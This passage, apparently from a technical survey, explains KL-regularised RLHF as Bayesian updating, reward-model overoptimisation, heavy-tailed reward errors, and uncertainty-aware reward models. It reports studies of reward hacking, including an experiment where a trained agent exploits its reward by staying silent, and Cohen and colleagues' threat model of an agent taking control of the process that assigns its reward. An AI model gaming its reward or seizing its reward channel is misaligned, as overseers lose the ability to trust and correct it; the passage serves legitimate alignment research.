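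Even with a perfect reward model, maximising reward alone would favour only the top-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues cite reports that reward maximisation made text less fluent and more repetitive in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They argue that penalising divergence from the reference policy prevents this, because the optimal policy then spreads probability across responses, and those with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference policy.

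### Where the reading is only formal

In place of observed data, Korbak and colleagues use an imaginary event, that the model is optimal, and define its probability given response y as exp(r(y)). This can be a probability only if no reward is above zero. If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting a constant from all of them ensures this without changing π*. This interpretation is literal when r(y) is the log of the probability that y is inoffensive. In that case, the optimal policy at β = 1 is exactly the reference policy conditioned on being inoffensive.

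The designer also chooses β, which determines how much weight the evidence gets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the higher-reward answer, which is odds of 2.72 to 1. At β = 1, the update multiplies the prior odds by 2.72, as it would for one label with an error rate of 0.27. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 2.72 ten times, as if ten such independent labels had all agreed. The formula does not include the number of labels people actually gave. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

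This prior is also a distribution over responses, whereas the priors in Bayesian reward learning are distributions over what people might want. A policy that gives the second answer a probability of 0.45 will write it 45% of the time, but this does not mean there is a 45% chance that people prefer it.

Some software penalises a different divergence. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the group. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that its penalty, as implemented, has the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π₀‖π), when the samples come from the current policy. The optimum then no longer has its exponential form. In the two-answer example, ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the second answer would have probability 0.59 at β = 0.5 and 0.91 at β = 0.1.

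### Responses the prior makes too rare

The prior also limits which responses training can make likely. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the update can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a correct proof that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts can reach a probability of about 2%, while one that it writes once in a billion attempts can reach only about 0.002%.

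Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a related limit on computation. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) over all prompts and responses, so it is high when the reference policy makes good responses rare. They study a simplified family of policies, in which training adjusts only a set of weights on fixed features. Any algorithm that learns about the model by sampling from it must then draw at least on the order of

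min{C, exp(R/β)}

responses. The number of labels does not have to grow in the same way. Methods that deliberately explore can need few labels even when C is large, and Foster and colleagues give one whose computing time is polynomial in C. A poor prior in this sense mainly costs computation.

### A reward model in place of people

All of this assumes that the reward is correct. Testing whether the prior protects against a wrong reward is difficult with human judges, because measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between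 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used both PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

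In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, Gao and colleagues found that

gold score = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and gold score = d(a − b log d) for PPO.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Its formula, chosen using results for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Training proxies on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance.

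Gao and colleagues found that PPO runs with different KL penalties all followed the same curve of gold score against divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping early would. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable gain in gold score. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other PPO experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits each step's distance from a recent policy, which slows the drift from the reference policy even without an explicit penalty.

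These experiments used 2022 models, but the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues also explain why some disappointment is unavoidable. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in gold score is then the gain in proxy score multiplied by

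Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

When the variances are equal, half of any apparent improvement is real. A Bayesian with a Gaussian prior over the gold score would calculate the same shrinkage. But under this model a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

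e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

A policy can exploit such a tail by occasionally producing extreme responses. Let q be the reference policy's probability of a reward above t. Raising this probability to c/t adds roughly c or more to the average reward and increases the divergence by about (c/t) log((c/t)/q). The table shows the divergence, in nats, from adding 10 to the average reward in this way.

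| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Cost if q = 1/t² (heavy tail) | Cost if q = e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10.0 |

When the reward has a heavy tail, the same gain in average reward requires less and less divergence from the reference policy as the responses become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. If the true utility has a light tail, such a policy has almost the same utility as the reference policy, despite its very high reward.

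When U has a heavy tail, the Bayesian formula gives no posterior, because the normalizing constant Z, the reference policy's average of exp(U/β), is infinite for every β.

If the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues say independence does not seem to hold in practice. The falling gold scores in the proxy experiments also suggest that real errors break at least one of these conditions.

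Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy or light tails, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, and its average reward would be about 0.02 higher.

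These tests suggest that the catastrophe is unlikely for those two reward models, which are small by current standards. Even with heavy tails, a training run might not reach the policies in the proof. A developer can rule out the failure by bounding the reward function above and below, but a bounded reward can still have ordinary errors.

### How much reward a penalty allows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula for the reward that the optimal policy gains at a given β:

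E_π*[r] − E_π₀[r] = β [KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*)].

The formula follows from the form of π*, which implies that log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z. The average of the left side is KL(π*‖π₀) under π* and −KL(π₀‖π*) under π₀. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes log Z and gives the result. In the two-answer example at β = 0.5, the divergences are 0.41 and 0.29 nats. Half their sum is 0.35, which is the increase in the second answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.45.

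When the reference policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues agrees with the earlier belief that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. They say that the formula disproves this belief, but in the normal case the optimal policy raises expected reward by σ²/β and has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy, so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This may also explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with √KL, which Korbak and colleagues listed as unexplained.

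The gain can also be written as a covariance under the reference policy, so a developer can estimate it before training from about a thousand sampled responses per prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to test how close real algorithms come to the limit, on a summarisation task and a safety task with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-n sampling came close at every divergence they tested, but PPO and GRPO fell well short, even after an extensive search for good settings. A policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore be a poor approximation to the theory's posterior.

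The experiment measured success by the same reward model that the algorithms optimised, so getting closer to the limit is useful only if that reward model is right. If it overrates a response by 1, the optimal policy's weight on that response, before normalisation, is too large by a factor of exp(1/β). Weakening the penalty from β = 0.5 to β = 0.1 raises this factor from 7.4 to 22,026.

How weak the penalty can safely be should depend on how many labels the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study this with a simple model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed divergence and p the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

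σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The label term comes from counting the relevant responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels provide no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among those 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that response's reward is about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

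Allowing a divergence much beyond log(2pM) therefore adds risk without benefit. Doubling the number of labels raises this limit by only 0.69 nats. With p = 0.01, for example, the limit is about 8.7 nats for 300,000 comparisons and about 9.4 for 600,000. The bound holds for noisy Bradley-Terry labels as well as perfect ones.

In an experiment like the 2022 one, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded each proxy's highest gold score. For the smallest proxy with perfect labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies with perfect labels, √(log M) had a clearer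 advantage.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. It used no human labels and no policy training. One of its two optimisation methods reweighted sampled responses by exp(r/β), which is the Bayesian update, and the other was best-of-n. The assumption of independent rewards is also strong, because it implies a prior in which a label on one response gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models are meant to generalise between responses, and the theory allows for this only through p.

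### When the prior is itself a learned imitation

A reference policy is a model of how people write, trained on a finite sample of their text. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes the penalty for departing from it unreliable for very capable agents. They assume that the people being imitated are trustworthy, at least in that they would never cause the outcomes a developer most wants to avoid.

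Staying close to an imitator of a trusted person does not guarantee staying close to the person, because KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it with probability 1%. The divergence of the person from the imitator, which training keeps small, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always presses the button has a divergence from the imitator of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which a typical budget might allow, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

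Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful Bayesian imitator cannot be sure that people would never press the button in a new situation. They analyse an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour so far. Its simplicity prior halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length.

For any program that fits the person's past behaviour and an event E that has never happened, there is a second program that copies the first until E happens, then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the data cannot change the odds of the second program relative to the first. Those odds stay at their prior value of at least 2^(−Δ), where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe E, the reward function, the target level of reward and a search for a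 good plan.

The same construction works for every program the imitator considers. After E, the imitator therefore assigns the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent can wait for E and then switch to that plan, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about 0.69Δ nats, however long it acts. If E and the reward function are simple to describe, this divergence may be small.

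Collecting more data about the person helps very little. As more simple events occur in the data, the simplest event that has never happened needs a longer description. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

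The danger also depends on high reward being a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. Such a plan can be simple to describe even if no person would carry it out, so a prior that favours simplicity is particularly unlikely to rule it out.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so the theorem describes an ideal that real language models may not resemble. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The policy's design limited its total divergence from Mixtral to a fixed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

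With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained a few empty replies, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies and so increased its reward. With 10 nats, it adopted silence less consistently. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence rarer.

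GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers silently ignore students in even that share of the training conversations, but they did not check the training data.

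The experiment shows that, within a modest budget, an agent can learn to do consistently what the base model would do only rarely. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that plans with nearly maximal reward are simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. The experiment also depends on a crude reward that gives half marks to an empty reply.

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the most probable hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.9 and assigns actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while the other has a posterior probability of 0.1 and assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the imitator keeps both hypotheses, it takes A with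 probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, never takes C, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

| | A | B | C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

Always choosing C has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the Bayesian average and an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator. If one of the retained hypotheses describes the person correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person.

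The guarantee depends on the prior giving the true description some probability, and on keeping enough hypotheses. Keeping more makes the true one less likely to be lost but makes the imitator ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the probability of asking eventually falls towards zero. They know of no practical way to compute the imitator for a large language model, so they could not test it. An ensemble might approximate it, but where a catastrophe is possible, they would trust one only with a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis.

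### The penalty in recent training reports

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularisation towards a predictive base model. Since 2025, however, several published methods for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and training rewards them for correct answers.

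The influential *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes the KL penalty from GRPO on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise, with a deduction for excessive length. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral AI's reasoning models, also removes the penalty, but for a more practical reason. The policy moved far from the reference model even with the penalty, and keeping a copy of the reference model in memory to calculate it was not worth the extra computation.

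*UloRL* (2025) also removes the KL penalty when training on extremely long outputs. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the DAPO objective without a KL term and bases its reward on an exact match with the correct answer.

Rewarding answers that pass a correctness check avoids much of the problem the KL penalty is meant to address, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. It also makes the Bayesian update nearly literal. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference policy conditioned on the response being correct, so correct responses keep their relative probabilities. If β is exactly zero, those probabilities need not be preserved, because every mixture of correct responses is equally good, including one that always gives the same solution.

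*DAPO* reports that sampled responses lost variety in early experiments with standard PPO and GRPO, with some groups becoming nearly identical. Both algorithms limit how far a token's probability can move in one update. The usual upper limit of 20% lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012. *DAPO* raises the limit to 28% so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and this preserved more variety. The change encourages exploration without tying the policy to the reference model.

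The changes in *DAPO* together raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. The paper reports the score after adding each technique in turn, but removing the KL penalty is not one of the steps, so the results do not show whether it helped.

None of these four works is evidence that the KL penalty is unnecessary when the reward comes from human preferences. *DAPO* describes staying near the initial model as part of the goal in RLHF, and avoids reward models because policies learn to exploit them. Developers who train on a learned reward still have that problem, and can address it by keeping the penalty, stopping training early, or lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain.

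## Language-model experiments on caution under reward uncertainty

A reward model's scores are least reliable for responses unlike those people have compared, and training tends to push a policy towards such responses when their scores are too high. One defence is to estimate how uncertain each score is and lower the uncertain ones. This requires a posterior over the reward model, or a substitute for one, and a rule that turns a spread of plausible scores into a single reward.

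### Approximating the posterior

For a model with billions of weights, researchers put a distribution over a small part and hold the rest fixed. The simplest choice is the last layer. A pretrained network turns the prompt and response into a vector of features z, and the reward is θ·z, much as in Brown and Niekum's method for Atari games. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ on each weight, the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the most probable θ, with inverse covariance

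H = λI + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses. The weight w is the slope of the logistic curve at the predicted reward gap. It is 1/4 when the two predicted rewards are equal and close to zero when they are far apart. The standard deviation of the reward for a response with features z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose λ is 1 and there are 100 comparisons between evenly matched responses, which differ by 1 in one feature and are the same in all others. The entry of H for that feature is 1 + 100/4 = 26, so the standard deviation of its weight falls from 1 to 0.20. The weight of a feature that never differs within a pair keeps a standard deviation of 1, so any response that relies on that feature gets an uncertain score.

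This works only if strange responses have unusual features, because the formula treats the features z as known exactly. If the network gives a meaningless response the same features as a good one, the meaningless response gets a high score with low uncertainty.

Low-rank adapters let the posterior include weights deeper in the network. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer weights to train. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the Laplace approximation to adapters and used the resulting reward model in best-of-n sampling.

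An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the standard deviation of its members' scores and needs no Gaussian. *RewardUQ* tests one ensemble of 20 small networks that share frozen features and another of 8 adapters. Each member starts from different random weights, and a penalty can keep it near them so that members still differ where the labels do not force them to agree. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less compute, trains one model and switches off random parts of it each time it scores a response.

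| Method | What varies | What the uncertainty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, last layer | The final weights, around one peak | Errors in the features; other peaks |
| Laplace, adapters | The adapter weights, around one peak | Errors in the pretrained weights; other peaks |
| Ensemble of small heads | Several small networks on the same features | Errors in the features |
| Ensemble of adapters | Several adapters on the same model | Errors in the pretrained weights |

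All four methods leave out uncertainty in the pretrained layers, which contain most of the model's weights and nearly everything it knows about language.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out another difficulty with ensembles. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores for each prompt, so members' scores can differ by a constant even when the members agree on every comparison. For example, if one member scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, the sample variance of each response's score is 50, although both members predict exactly the same preference.

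If the developer subtracts a multiple of the variance, both responses lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. But a rule that takes the lowest score in the ensemble would use only the first member's scores. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem by penalising members for scores far from zero. Xu and colleagues avoid it by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in reward, which the labels do determine.

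### Three rewards from one posterior

Let p(r) be the learner's distribution over the reward of one response. Policy training needs a single number for that reward, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two candidates.

The first follows from Korbak and colleagues' interpretation of the KL penalty, in which exp(r/β) is the probability of an imaginary event, that the model is optimal. If r is uncertain, the laws of probability require averaging this probability over p(r). A response with a known reward of r̃ would have probability exp(r̃/β). Setting the two equal gives

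r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

For a Gaussian reward with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). The exponential curve bends upwards, so a chance of a very high reward adds more than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. Uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about over-optimisation wants.

The cautious version needs an extra assumption. An adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q in order to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β for each nat by which Q diverges from p:

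r̃ = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)}.

Mathematically, this is KL-regularised training with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), so low rewards become more probable, and the result is

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

For a Gaussian this is μ − σ²/(2β). The paper uses the same β for the adversary's costs and the policy's KL penalty, though the two need not be equal.

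A third candidate is the mean. The usual training objective contains the expected reward, and averaging this over p(r) gives μ with no correction for uncertainty. This agrees with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the posterior mean reward. If the prior and likelihood are right, a developer can choose the response with the highest posterior mean from thousands, and it will on average be as good as predicted.

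The argument for caution is therefore that the posterior is wrong. A neural network's average score may be far too high for exactly the responses that training finds. But the same faults can make the variance σ² too small for those responses, which makes the deduction too small as well.

Suppose eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4. The table shows the other effective rewards, including the Gaussian shortcut μ − σ²/(2β), computed with the sample variance of 1.6.

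| β | Averaging exp(r/β) | Cautious, exact | Cautious, Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.94 | −0.60 | −1.80 |

Suppose all ten models score another response 1. The disputed response has the higher mean, but at β = 1 the undisputed one has the higher cautious value. At β = 0.25, the Gaussian approximation gives the disputed response a value of −1.80, although no model scores it below −1. The exact formula can't give a value below the lowest score in the ensemble.

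The cautious formula includes three older rules for combining an ensemble's scores. It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. When the scores follow a Gaussian distribution, it matches the third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Developers have usually tuned that multiple by trial and error, but in the formula it is 1/(2β).

For small ensembles, *A Unifying Lens* still recommends the Gaussian shortcut, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. If p(r) has a heavy lower tail, the exact cautious value can be minus infinity, and the paper suggests using a measure such as a low percentile instead, similar to the one Brown and colleagues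 used in Atari games. The paper is purely theoretical, so evidence on whether caution helps has to come from other work.

### Errors that ensemble members share

The three older rules come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which used ensembles of three to ten reward models. According to *A Unifying Lens*, that paper found that the cautious rules reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling and PPO, but also found that the members of an ensemble can share failures. Taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members' errors were correlated.

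Adding members to an ensemble does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each member's score is the true reward, plus an error common to all members with standard deviation 1, plus an error of its own with standard deviation 0.5. The variance between members' scores is then about 0.25, and a penalty based on disagreement measures only this variance. The average score of ten members has an error variance of 1.025, and using a thousand members would lower it only to 1.00025.

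Ensemble members trained on the same labels are likely to share errors. If annotators prefer long answers, every member learns to give them higher scores, and all the members score a long, empty response highly. Members that start from the same pretrained model may also make the same errors on unusual text. In both cases, the members disagree little where their scores are most misleading.

### Sparse, non-negative rewards

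A prior can also make a reward model less likely to learn such shortcuts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* introduces BNRM, a reward model based on this idea. A network describes each response by 1,024 non-negative factors. Each factor has its own non-negative weight, which is the same for all responses. The reward is the sum of the factors multiplied by their weights.

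BNRM places a Gamma(1, 1) prior on both the factors and their shared weights, which makes zero the most probable value. A factor that only sometimes predicts people's choices, such as length, should therefore end up with a shared weight near zero, so a response can gain little by having more of it. Variational inference approximates the posterior over the factors and weights. BNRM relies mainly on the prior's shape for protection, rather than on lowering uncertain scores.

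The prior has less influence than Bayes' rule would give it. The researchers multiplied the pull towards the prior by a coefficient η and found that 10⁻⁵ worked best. Their algorithm averages the labels' log likelihood instead of summing it, so with 40,000 labels the correct coefficient on the shared weights would be 1/40,000, and 10⁻⁵ is 0.4 times that. On each response's own factors, however, the pull is thousands of times too weak.

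The researchers trained reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, starting from two of Google's language models, Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The ensemble follows Coste and colleagues. InfoRM, which is not an ensemble, limits how much information about a response can reach the reward.

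| Starting model | Comparisons | Ordinary reward model | Ensemble | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.0% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 77.5% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% |

The ensemble gained at most 2.1 points over a single ordinary model and in one case did slightly worse. BNRM gained 8.0 points with the weaker starting model and fewer labels, but only 2.0 with the stronger one and more labels. Replacing Gemma 2B with Gemma 2 2B raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.2 points, more than any method in the table did. Applying BNRM to an already strong 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its accuracy from 93.1% to 93.6%.

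A prior should help most when labels are few, and on RewardBench, BNRM trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. With 25% of 40,000 labels wrong and Gemma 2 2B as the starting model, BNRM still reached 80.6%, compared with 67.5% for the ordinary model. But GRM, a non-Bayesian method that regularises the network's internal features, reached 78.8% on the same labels, so most of the improvement did not require a posterior.

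BNRM also reduced the influence of length on reward. On a set of pairs where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for BNRM. Accuracy on this set rose only 2.7 points from the ordinary model's 33.6%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing, so reducing the influence of length was evidently not enough to identify the better response.

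The researchers then trained two 8-billion-parameter language models with PPO, using a BNRM of the same size as the reward model. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight standard tests, but the averages printed for the models before training do not match the individual scores. Recalculating the averages from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. For the first model, a trivia test and a reading test account for 7.0 of the 7.5 points. For the second, four of the five other methods compared had a higher average than BNRM.

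Two human experts also compared answers from the first trained model with those from the same model before training. Over 50 pairs, they preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the untrained one 31% of the time; the rest were ties. This suggests that training improved the answers, but it does not show that BNRM was responsible, because the experts did not judge a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

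### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler setting in which to test caution, because the policy doesn't change and only the choice among its responses does. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a penalty for unfamiliar responses:

score = reward − λ × prediction error.

The error comes from a second network trained to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for a response. This network trains on the language model's own answers to ordinary prompts, so it predicts well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones. The method needs prompts but no preference labels. It uses the error as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty, but it is not Bayesian because it has no prior or likelihood.

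Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They tested on three benchmarks with known answers: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the second network only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

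| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, nearly reaching zero on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the fall, and accuracy at 512 samples was 9.6 points higher with it than without it. But if a developer already knew the best number of samples, the penalty would have added only 3.3 points on GSM8K and about 1 point on each of the other two benchmarks.

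On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward did better than combining the two. The penalty is not based on whether an answer is correct, so it can only favor typical responses. This still improved accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard. A single sample was one of the settings tested, so one random response was correct at most 17.3% of the time, whereas the most familiar of 512 was correct 22.1% of the time. In these tests, the penalty therefore acted less as a correction for uncertain rewards than as a preference for what the language model usually writes, which is also the purpose of the KL penalty.

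The features matter, however. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's features, but 74.9% at the same penalty strength when it predicted the output of a random network. Two large versions of the second network predicted the features about twice as well as four small ones, but their GSM8K accuracy was lower, at 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also predicts the features of unusual responses well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from typical ones.

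In one example, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and did not give its answer in the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another question, a short, correct and properly formatted response rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring the expected format.

Yu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with linear rewards, that the penalised choice beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows as √(log n). They acknowledge that the proof needs strong assumptions.

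### Does the uncertainty track the error?

A penalty is useful only if it lowers the scores most likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tests this for four methods: a Laplace approximation for the last layer, an ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of adapters, and Monte Carlo dropout. Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. The paper counts a prediction that one response is better than another as confident if their intervals do not overlap.

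They started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion that the Skywork project had already trained as reward models. They then trained each on one of three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. To rank the methods, they combined accuracy and confidence into one score. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the score is

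C_T/(T + 0.2F) − C_F/(F + 0.2T).

No method was best everywhere:

- The last-layer Laplace approximation had the highest score in most settings.
- The ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback.
- The ensemble of adapters and Monte Carlo dropout did better than both when the starting model was general-purpose, because they can adjust the network and depend less on the features it starts with.

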